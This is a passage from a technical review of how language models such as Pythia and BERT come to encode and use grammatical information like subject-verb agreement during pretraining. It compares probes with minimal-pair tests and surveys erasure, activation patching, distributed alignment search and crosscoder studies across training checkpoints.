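| Later checkpoint of the same run | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | wrong |

The first two rows give the same result, so a wrong judgement alongside a high probe score doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information. The model may use it and still assign a higher probability to the wrong sentence because that sentence contains a much more common word.

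Correct judgements are just as ambiguous. Manna and colleagues thought that common short word sequences could explain 30 of the 34 sets on which OPT had the right preference throughout. Some of these sets test agreement between neighbouring words, as in "this sketch" against "this sketches". Choshen and colleagues found that GPT-2's accuracies early in training resembled those of models that use the preceding words but not their order. Later, the accuracies became more similar to those of models based on short ordered sequences, and then that similarity weakened too.

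Familiar phrases can also help models judge grammaticality. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* divided BLiMP pairs by whether the decisive phrase from either sentence, such as "this sketch", occurred word for word in the training text. In five sets, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on pairs with such a phrase 100 to 900 steps before they did on the others. Random divisions of the same size did not produce these delays in most runs. This comparison doesn't rule out word frequency as the cause, however, because phrases that occur in the text probably contain more common words.

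Word frequency can also make an onset look too early. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms began to rise before about 100 million tokens, or step 48, far earlier than the rise in syntactic probe scores near step 1,000. But PolyPythias runs were still learning general token frequencies at step 256, so part of the early rise could come from common words becoming more probable in any context.

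The last two rows of the table show how judgements can get worse while the probe curve stays flat. The grammatical information keeps the same effect, but the other cues begin to favour the wrong answer. Choshen and colleagues describe a related case in which a simple rule gives the right answer by accident. One test set contrasts pronouns such as "she" with reflexives such as "herself", and a model that always prefers the pronoun gets a perfect score. In another, the model only has to prefer "not ever" to "probably ever". Accuracy on such sets can drop when a model stops relying on the shortcut, even if its grasp of grammar is improving. Judgements could also get worse because the model has stopped using the grammatical information, and the two curves alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

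### Removing local cues from the test

Researchers can cancel some of the other cues by testing each verb form with both a singular and a plural subject. Take "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", each followed by "is" or "are". The word before the verb is the same in both, so it should favour one verb form equally in both. Let *c* be the advantage that this word and general frequency give to "are". The model's preference for the correct verb is then

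$$\text{plural: } g_{\text{pl}} + c, \qquad \text{singular: } g_{\text{sg}} - c,$$

and the sum is *g*<sub>pl</sub> + *g*<sub>sg</sub>, without *c*. If both *g* values are 1.5 and *c* is −2, the preferences are −0.5 and 3.5. Accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but the average preference of 1.5 reveals that the subject's number affects the verb.

This design doesn't exclude every shortcut. A model could associate "keys" with "are" wherever the two words occur, without identifying the subject. Adding sentences such as "The cabinet for the keys is" would help, because the plural noun there is not the subject.

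### Matching the probe to the test

A comparison is easiest to interpret when the probe and the test require the same information. A part-of-speech probe and an island test require different information. "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" contain the same words with the same parts of speech, so perfect tagging would not reveal which question is grammatical. A probe that predicts which words belong to the same phrase as "which" would match the island test better.

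For subject-verb agreement in a left-to-right model, the natural choice is a probe that predicts the subject's number from the vector just before the verb. The model predicts the verb from that position, so in "The keys to the cabinet are" the probe would use the vector for "cabinet". The researcher can then run the probe and the minimal-pair test on the same sentences at every checkpoint. Even a large difference in timing means little if the two tests are not matched in this way. For example, Pythia's agreement accuracy was already high at step 2,000, while average probe scores kept rising until about step 10,000, but none of those probes predicted the subject's number.

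Agarwal and colleagues made matched comparisons on 32 finished models. They first checked whether models with better syntactic probe scores also did better on BLiMP. None of their three probes had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy across all of BLiMP. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, which tests reflexives such as "themselves". But a control probe trained on similarity between word meanings predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so such an isolated correlation may have nothing to do with syntax.

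They then chose four difficult BLiMP sets and looked at the one dependency most relevant to each pair, such as the link between subject and verb. On three of the sets, the structural probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If the probe is right with probability *p* and the model with probability *q*, independently of each other, they match with probability

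$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, unrelated results would match 54% of the time, so a match rate near one half is about what to expect from them at moderate accuracies. If both accuracies were 90%, unrelated results would match 82% of the time. A match rate is therefore informative only alongside the two accuracies.

These results are evidence against using a general parsing score to predict grammatical judgements in finished models. They don't show how parsing and judgement scores develop within one training run, where both start low and can change much more than they vary between finished models. Identifying a verb's subject is also different from identifying whether that subject is singular or plural, which the model must do to choose between "is" and "are".

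*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* made a matched comparison during training. It averaged the differences between the final-layer vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the pairs with familiar phrases, then tested whether the resulting direction separated the two kinds of sentence in the remaining pairs. Separation improved clearly for three of the five phenomena, and irregular participles were already separable early in training.

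In a set that contrasts sentences such as "The students perform" and "The student perform", separation stayed near chance even though judgements reached 80% accuracy in two of three runs. The model assigned the sentences different probabilities, so it must have had some information that distinguished them. The measure probably missed this information because it used a single direction in the last word's vector, and a model can use information to predict a word without keeping it in that form afterwards.

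### What agreement between the curves adds

When a matched probe and a balanced minimal-pair test improve together, they provide stronger evidence than either does alone. The probe shows that the information is available where the model makes its prediction, and the test shows that the model's preferences vary with that information. If the same timing recurs across seeds, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

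A correlation over checkpoints adds little to this, however, because most abilities improve during training. If a number probe scores 60, 80, 90 and 95 at four checkpoints and an unrelated grammar test scores 50, 62, 70 and 74, their correlation is 0.997. The agreement curve should therefore follow the number probe more closely than control probes or probes for other grammatical properties. At a single checkpoint, researchers can also check whether the model judges a sentence correctly more often when the probe is right about it. They should compare sentences of similar length and word frequency, because some sentences are harder for both the probe and the model.

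Even if the probe's results and the model's grammatical judgements matched closely on every sentence, this would not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. A model might store the subject's number in two places, with the probe decoding one copy and the verb prediction depending on the other. If both copies developed together during pretraining, the two curves would look the same as in a model that used the copy the probe found.

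## Testing whether decoded information is used

Because a probe is trained separately from the language model, it can decode information that the model's later layers ignore. To test whether a checkpoint uses the information, researchers change its representations but not its parameters. The attention penalty that Chen and colleagues applied during training, by contrast, changed the parameters. Tests that change only the representations therefore show what a given checkpoint uses, but not what the model needed in order to learn.

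### Why a good probe score does not show use

Take again a model that stores a noun's number in two places. Two entries of the noun's vector, *a* and *b*, are both 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but the later layers use only *a*:

$$\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is}) = 3.5\,a.$$

A probe can decode number perfectly from *b*, but changing *b* has no effect on the verb. A probe that receives the whole vector may rely on either entry or both, because its training labels contain no information about how the later layers work.

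Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on examples that all had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it. Probes can also find information that a model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted an LSTM's states using the gradients of a probe for grammatical number. According to Belinkov, this had little effect on the LSTM's general performance but improved its performance on examples designed to test agreement.

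### Where unused information comes from

Probe scores at step 0 show that some decodable information doesn't come from training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines how training can also add features that don't help predict the next token. In "The keys are", the number of "keys" helps predict the next word, so the model can learn it directly. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the number of "keys" does little to help predict "to", but the error at "are" can train the model to store the number at "keys" in advance. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. They also describe circuit sharing, in which a calculation that helps at one position also runs at others where it doesn't help, because the model applies the same parameters at every position.

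Rofin and colleagues tested this account on a Transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of squares that had no effect on the legal next moves, though less accurately than the state of squares that did. The researchers then split each training update into three parts to estimate the direct contribution and the contributions of pre-caching and circuit sharing. For the irrelevant squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval from −4.7 to 2.7), pre-caching contributed a little (0.6 to 3.1), and circuit sharing contributed more (2.9 to 9.9).

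Simple syntax may not need this explanation. Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, and in some of them stopped errors at later tokens from shaping earlier vectors. This raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly changed probe scores for parts of speech and dependency labels, so these models apparently learned this information mainly because it helped predict the next token.

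Because of pre-caching, researchers testing for use should also check predictions after the next word. If they changed the vector for "keys" and checked only the prediction of "to", they would miss any effect on the prediction of "are".

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's final vectors and checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it relied on. For a probe with one weight vector *θ*, the edited vector is

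$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^\top h}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta.$$

That probe now gives every word the same score, but a new probe might still find the property along another direction. They therefore kept training new probes and deleting the directions they used, until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

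Word prediction could also get worse because the vectors had lost too much information overall. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. In a separate control, they supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer to see whether the labels alone made up for the loss.

When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions cut it only to 54.6%. With the words visible, a probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found no significant correlation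 between probe accuracy and how much the property mattered for word prediction, but six properties are too few to rule one out.

INLP was too destructive to test dependency relations properly. It deleted 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but deleting random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE deletes equally few directions and provably removes all linear information about the property.

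| Property | Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Dependency relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
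| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, deleting random directions reduced performance more than removing dependency relations did, so the INLP result is not evidence that the model uses those relations. The more precise methods do provide evidence of use, but the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency relations with these methods lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 for INLP, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

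The table shows accuracy on visible words, which BERT can largely copy from its input. A word's part of speech helps identify it, so removing that information may make the word itself harder to recover. Predicting hidden words is closer to BERT's pretraining task.

Even a precise method also removes information that is correlated with the property. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, point out that researchers often can't be sure that an edit to a representation changed only one property. Amini and colleagues edited sentences instead, for example changing the Spanish "el programador talentoso" to "la programadora talentosa". Probes that predicted gender from sentence-level representations scored above 90% on the original data but only about 60% once the data included the edited sentences. Much of the probes' accuracy had probably come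 from other content that tends to occur with one gender, and deleting the directions the probes used would have removed some of that content too.

### Erasing number from BERT

Many words don't depend on a given grammatical property, so general word prediction is an insensitive test of whether a model uses it. Lasri and colleagues instead tested BERT on choosing between verb forms such as "goes" and "go", which requires grammatical number. They used INLP to erase number at one position in one layer, then measured the drop in accuracy, which the table gives in percentage points.

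| Layer | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting random directions in these layers lowered performance by at most one point, so general damage does not explain the large drops. BERT evidently depends on information about grammatical number at the subject's position in the lower layers and at the verb's position in the upper layers.

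By the middle layers, a linear probe could recover nearly all the number information at the hidden verb, but erasing it there had almost no effect until layer 9. Later layers could presumably restore it from the subject and other words. Similarly, accuracy hardly changed when Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in a single layer, but blocking it for all words across layers 2 to 8 lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points. Testing one layer at a time would therefore have missed how much BERT depends on this attention.

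### Swapping activations between minimal pairs

Erasing information can produce vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training. Activation swapping, also called activation patching, instead replaces activations with ones the model computed on another real sentence. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores the activations of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If this makes "are" more probable as the next word, the component passes on something that depends on the subject's number.

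Yao and colleagues measure the effect with the agreement gap, the average difference in log probability between the two verb forms:

$$G = \log P(\text{is}) - \log P(\text{are}).$$

For a model that handles agreement correctly, the gap is positive for the original sentence, *G*<sub>orig</sub>, and negative for the other one, *G*<sub>other</sub>. Ablation means replacing a component's activations with their average over many sentences. With *G*<sub>abl</sub> for the gap after ablation and *G*<sub>swap</sub> for the gap after a swap,

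$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{abl}}}{G_{\text{orig}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{other}}}.$$

Suppose the gap is 3.5 for the original sentence and −3.5 for the other. If ablation reduces it to 0.7, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.5 - 0.7}{3.5} = 0.8.$$

If the swap moves it to −1.4, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.5 - (-1.4)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = \frac{4.9}{7} = 0.7.$$

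In the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. They found the circuit using sentences like the one about the key, but on examples from Wikipedia its necessity was still 73% and its sufficiency 82%. They don't consider the circuit the complete mechanism, since another head carries a weaker number signal.

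High sufficiency means that changing this component is enough to change the verb while the rest of the model is still running. It doesn't show that the component could handle agreement alone. High necessity can also be misleading, because an ablation that severely damages the model brings the gap to zero and gives a necessity of 1, whatever the component does. Yao and colleagues left one early component out of their search because ablating it damaged the model generally.

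A backup component can have the opposite effect. Suppose head A carries the number signal, and head B supplies it only when A's signal is missing. Ablating A leaves the gap at 3.5, so A's necessity is 0, and ablation alone would suggest that A does nothing. Swapping A's activations gives the model a clear plural signal, so B stays inactive and the gap moves to −3.5, which makes A's sufficiency 1.

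A swap also transfers everything else that differs between the two sentences. At the subject's position in the lowest layers, swapping the whole vector is nearly the same as replacing the word "key" with "keys". The verb is bound to change, so the result shows little about how the model encodes number.

### Learning which direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) narrows the swap to a chosen part of the vector, in the simplest case a single direction. With *a* for a direction of length 1, and *h*<sub>orig</sub> and *h*<sub>other</sub> for the vectors from the two sentences, the edited vector is

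$$h' = h_{\text{orig}} + (a^\top h_{\text{other}} - a^\top h_{\text{orig}})\,a.$$

If *a* is (1, 0), *h*<sub>orig</sub> is (2, 5) and *h*<sub>other</sub> is (−1, 3), the result is (−1, 5), which differs from *h*<sub>orig</sub> only along *a*. The researcher holds the model fixed and trains *a* to make the other sentence's verb as probable as possible. Unlike a probe, which learns from grammatical labels, DAS learns from how this change affects the model's predictions.

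Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared several ways of finding a direction, using 29 linguistic tasks. They measured how much each swap changed the difference in log probability between the two possible next words. In the agreement example above, this change is 3.5 − (−1.4) = 4.9. In Pythia-410M, the average change was 10.24 for DAS, 3.69 for a linear probe's direction and 0.05 for a random one. The probe directions therefore did affect the model's predictions, but much less than the directions trained to do so.

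Part of DAS's advantage comes from its flexibility. Arora and colleagues found that DAS could also make the model produce arbitrary outputs, so they added a control task, as Hewitt and Liang had done for probes. After they adjusted for this task, the probe scored 4.20 and DAS scored 3.96.

The learned direction can also fit accidental features of the training sentences, since in Pythia-1B it has 2,048 adjustable numbers. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, trained DAS on filler-gap sentences and tested it on sentences with new words and a new template. The directions failed to generalise, while swapping whole activations gave similar results on both sets. As a further check, they strengthened three attention heads that the swaps had identified, and accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sets improved or stayed the same.

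In Yao and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, one direction in the head's output had about the same effect as the whole head, with necessity and sufficiency both at 71%. The remaining 255 dimensions had almost no effect. The result held with three random seeds for DAS.

### When a probe's direction is the wrong one to change

A direction can be good for detecting a property and poor for changing it. Let *n* be 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let *z* be unrelated variation that affects two entries of a vector equally:

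$$h = (n + z,\; z).$$

Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly *n*, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But the model stores number only in the first entry. Moving the vector along the probe's direction also changes the second entry, which later layers may use for something else.

Linear discriminant analysis is a classifier that corrects for unrelated variation. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, its directions had an average effect of 0.34 in Pythia-410M, compared with 3.22 for the plain difference between the two classes' average vectors. This may be partly because 400 training examples were too few to estimate the correction well for vectors of 1,024 numbers.

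Lasri and colleagues found a similar case in BERT. A probe they trained on nouns and visible verbs together also decoded number accurately at hidden verbs. Yet erasing the directions learned from this mixed training set at hidden verbs had little effect on agreement. Erasing directions learned from hidden verbs alone did affect it.

Xun added each probe's direction to Pythia's activations and found no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. Xun interprets this as a test of whether a direction that can decode information can also steer the model, not as proof that steering is impossible.

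The mismatch also occurs outside grammar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into many smaller features. Intervening on features selected partly for how strongly they activated changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as intervening on those best aligned with the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer vectors changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little about the count from them, so a low probe score doesn't justify skipping the intervention.

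Gradients can be used to screen a probe's directions with less computation. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the squared gradient of the next-token loss lies in the subspace that a probe uses. A probe for 17 parts of speech uses 16 dimensions, so in a 1,024-dimensional model a random subspace of that size would capture 1.6% on average. A share of 6.25% would be four times that average. They take the logarithm of this ratio and subtract the value for a control task. The result shows how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those directions, but not whether a full change from singular to plural would alter the verb.

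### Which null results are informative

A null result is informative if the intervention would have had an effect had the model been using the information. Lasri and colleagues' null results for the subject in layers 9 to 12 meet this standard, because number was still decodable there and the same method had reduced performance by over 20 points in lower layers. The results therefore show that BERT no longer needed number at the subject position in layers 9 to 12.

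Their null results for the hidden verb in layers 1 to 8 support a weaker conclusion, because later layers could restore what the edit removed. Researchers can check for this by training new probes on the layers above the edit. They should also change several components or positions together, in case some act as backups for others. In a standard Transformer, replacing the vectors at every position in a layer with those from the other sentence makes the rest of the calculation identical to that sentence's, so sufficiency must be 1. Researchers can start from this full swap and reduce it until the effect disappears.

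The meaning of a null result depends on how the direction was found. If changing activations along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use another direction in the same layer. If DAS finds no effective direction even on its own training sentences, that is stronger evidence that none exists, because DAS searches for directions that have an effect and is flexible enough to find spurious ones. This result still doesn't rule out that the model uses information spread over several dimensions or encoded non-linearly.

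The estimate also has to be precise. A necessity of 0.02 rules out a large dependence on the component if its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, but not if it runs from −0.4 to 0.44. Precision is hardest to get at early checkpoints. If the model does not yet prefer the correct verb, *G*<sub>orig</sub> is close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a tiny change into a large necessity. Studies that compare checkpoints should therefore report the raw gaps as well as the ratios.

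## What interventions across checkpoints have found

Repeating an intervention on a series of checkpoints can show when a model starts to use grammatical information and whether it later handles that information differently. Few studies have done this for syntax, and the most detailed one concerns subject-verb agreement.

### Agreement in eleven Pythia runs

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in the ten seeds of Pythia-410M and in one run of Pythia-1B. Their main test sentences had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". The sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. A model got credit for a pair only if it preferred the right verb form in both sentences.

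Through step 512, every model got both sentences right in fewer than 2% of pairs, although random guessing would give 25%. The models preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural, so they got only one sentence right in almost every pair. Scoring each sentence separately would have put their accuracy near 50%. By step 2,000, the median accuracy on pairs across the ten seeds was 96.9%.

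Behaviour then changed little. The median accuracy at the end of training was 91.7%, and the median agreement gap went from 3.35 to 3.39. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. Its errors at the end of training were in sentences where the noun just before the verb differed in number from the subject.

### Fewer neurons for the same behaviour

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by how much each one supported the correct verb, which they estimated from its activation and the gradient of the agreement gap. They then intervened on the highest-ranked neurons together and looked for the smallest group with a necessity and a sufficiency of at least 50%:

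$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \text{necessity and sufficiency of the top } k \text{ neurons} \ge 50\%\}.$$

The counts are estimates, interpolated between the only values tested, which were powers of two. The table gives the median and range for the ten Pythia-410M seeds, calculated from the published counts.

| Step | Median of ten seeds | Range | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 473 | 345 to 766 | 555 |
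| 5,000 | 154 | 68 to 357 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 29 to 349 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 20 | 14 to 178 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 9 to 58 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 22 | 6 to 255 | 31 |

Between steps 2,000 and 18,000, the median fell to about a twenty-fourth of its starting value, although the models already handled agreement well at step 2,000. The later, smaller groups consisted mostly of neurons from the earlier, larger ones. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. The effect had therefore become concentrated in neurons that already contributed to agreement.

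Some seeds did not follow the typical course. Seed 5 still needed 178 neurons at step 18,000 and dropped to 29 only by the end of training. In two other seeds, the count rose again after reaching its minimum, from 23 to 48 in seed 2 and from 24 to 58 in seed 9, but most of the earlier neurons stayed in the group.

The two runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4, replaced almost all of their neurons between step 50,000 and the end of training. Seed 3 kept none of its 12 neurons, and seed 4 kept one of 35. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it, but seed 3's agreement curve stayed stable and so did not reveal that its neurons had changed.

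The count covers only neurons at the subject's position, and its trend depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues think this is because the finished model relies more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb.

### A change of attention heads

The heads that carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb also changed. The table gives the smaller of necessity and sufficiency, as a percentage, for three heads in Pythia-1B. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

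| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

At first, the two heads in layer 15 contributed nearly all of the effect. The head in layer 13 overtook them between steps 8,000 and 18,000, and its contribution kept growing until the end of training. To test whether neurons also began sending their signals through different heads, Yao and colleagues altered one neuron at a time, then repeated the change while holding one head at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Neurons that had sent their signal through head 7 of layer 15 gradually began sending it through the head in layer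 13.

The early heads took information about grammatical number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end of training, the new head in layer 13 also took some from the preposition, with an effect of 0.18 compared with 0.38 for the subject, so some of the information had evidently been copied to the preposition first.

In four of the ten Pythia-410M seeds (0, 1, 5 and 7), the most important head at step 2,000 was still the most important at the end of training. It changed in the other six. Those six include both runs with loss spikes, so it changed in four of the eight stable runs. The new most important head was in an earlier layer in three seeds, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The three most important heads changed to some extent in every run. The most important head therefore often changes, but a complete handover like the one in Pythia-1B does not always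 happen.

### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

For the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of one attention head in layer 13 and 18 neurons. The circuit's necessity and sufficiency are both about 80%. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, act at the subject's position. Their activations are high for plural nouns and close to zero for singular nouns and words that are not nouns.

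The other eight components act at the position where the model predicts the verb, in layers 14 and 15. Three favour the correct verb form and five work against it. Replacing the activations of those five with their averages widened the agreement gap by 24.7%.

The circuit also worked for sentences with relative clauses, such as "The guard that the doctor liked", with necessity and sufficiency between 76% and 89%. Its sufficiency dropped to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may be specific to predictions made directly after a noun phrase.

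They chose the components partly by hand, from 21 candidate neurons, and don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or best. The 18-neuron figure isn't comparable with the 555 at step 2,000, because that count covers only the subject's position and uses a different criterion.

### Does this conflict with a stable algorithm?

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) reported that Pythia models keep the same algorithm while the components that implement it change. They looked for circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a contrasting sentence.

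In Pythia-160M, the attention heads that copied names to the output changed during training. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and performance stayed stable.

But Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the algorithm only on indirect object identification, the task with one repeated name that Dahiya and Blondin also used. In the finished Pythia-160M, the algorithm has three stages. Some heads detect the repeated name, a second group uses this to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. To measure each stage at earlier checkpoints, they compared two ablation effects:

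$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could influence that stage}}.$$

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

For agreement, Tigges and colleagues tracked behaviour and the circuit's components and size, but not the algorithm it implements, so their results don't conflict with those of Yao and colleagues. Both groups found that components can change while behaviour stays much the same.

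The studies differ on how size changes over training, probably because they counted different things. Tigges and colleagues, who saw no clear trend, treated a layer's whole feed-forward block, with thousands of neurons, as one component. A block would count once whether five or 500 of its neurons mattered.

In coarse terms, Pythia-1B's algorithm for agreement stayed the same from step 1,000 on. At every checkpoint, the model encodes the subject's number, carries it to the end of the phrase and adjusts the verb. A finer description would show a change, because it would have to include the later route through the preposition. Applying the ratio above to each of these stages would test directly whether the algorithm stayed the same.

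Even for indirect objects, the stability claim applies only after the circuit has formed. *Copying Before Suppression* covers the earlier period, when Pythia models prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000 in Pythia-160M, the correct name's average log probability was 0.75 lower than the repeated name's. Information at the second mention of the repeated name contributed to this error, since replacing the vectors there with random ones of the same length put the correct name ahead by 0.17. By the end of training, the correct prediction depended on that information, and the same replacement turned a lead of 3.79 into a deficit of 0.34.

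Dahiya and Blondin also took the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model and copied its parameters into the early checkpoint. In the three models they tested, this change alone recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that came with the rest of training. Researchers who only trace the final circuit backwards could miss such an earlier arrangement. Yao and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for important neurons and heads separately at each checkpoint.

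### Features matched across checkpoints

A head keeps its layer and number throughout training, so researchers can follow it from one checkpoint to the next. A direction in a layer's vectors has no such label. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, matched directions with a crosscoder, a small network that receives the vectors for the same token from two or three checkpoints and describes them with one shared list of features:

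$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_c.$$

Here *x*<sub>c</sub> is the vector from checkpoint *c*, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction *x̂*<sub>c</sub> close to *x*<sub>c</sub> while keeping most features at zero for any one token. Each checkpoint has its own matrices, but all checkpoints share the features *f*.

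Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. To find each feature's effect on agreement, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the log probability of the wrong verb relative to the correct one. They then compared checkpoints by each one's share of the total effect:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{effect}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{effect}_{c'}|}.$$

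The table gives four of the features for Pythia-1B. At 2 million tokens per step, the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens are steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
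| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the influential features responded to particular words or endings, while later ones more often responded to a whole grammatical class. New features continued to gain influence between 4 billion tokens and the end of training, although accuracy on agreement had levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend up to 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, languages shared more of their most influential agreement features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, though accuracy was similar at both.

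These effects are estimated from gradients. To check them, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the ten most influential features for each agreement task, one at a time. Ranking these features by their shares gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their measured effects, with average rank correlations of 0.945 for Pythia-1B and 0.952 for OLMo-1B. This supports the comparison for the most influential features but provides little evidence about the many weak ones.

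The shares also leave out the direction of an effect. If a feature raises the correct verb's advantage by 0.2 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.2 at another, its share is 0.5 at each, the same as if it had helped equally at both. The crosscoder also describes later checkpoints less well. Replacing the original vectors with its reconstructions raised Pythia's prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training. The features may therefore miss some of what the finished model uses.

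### Filler-gap dependencies in a model trained on child-scale data

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained on about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They tested questions such as "What did the student read" and topicalised sentences such as "The book, the student read". In both, the object has moved to the front, so the sentence can end after "read", whereas "Did the student read" still needs an object.

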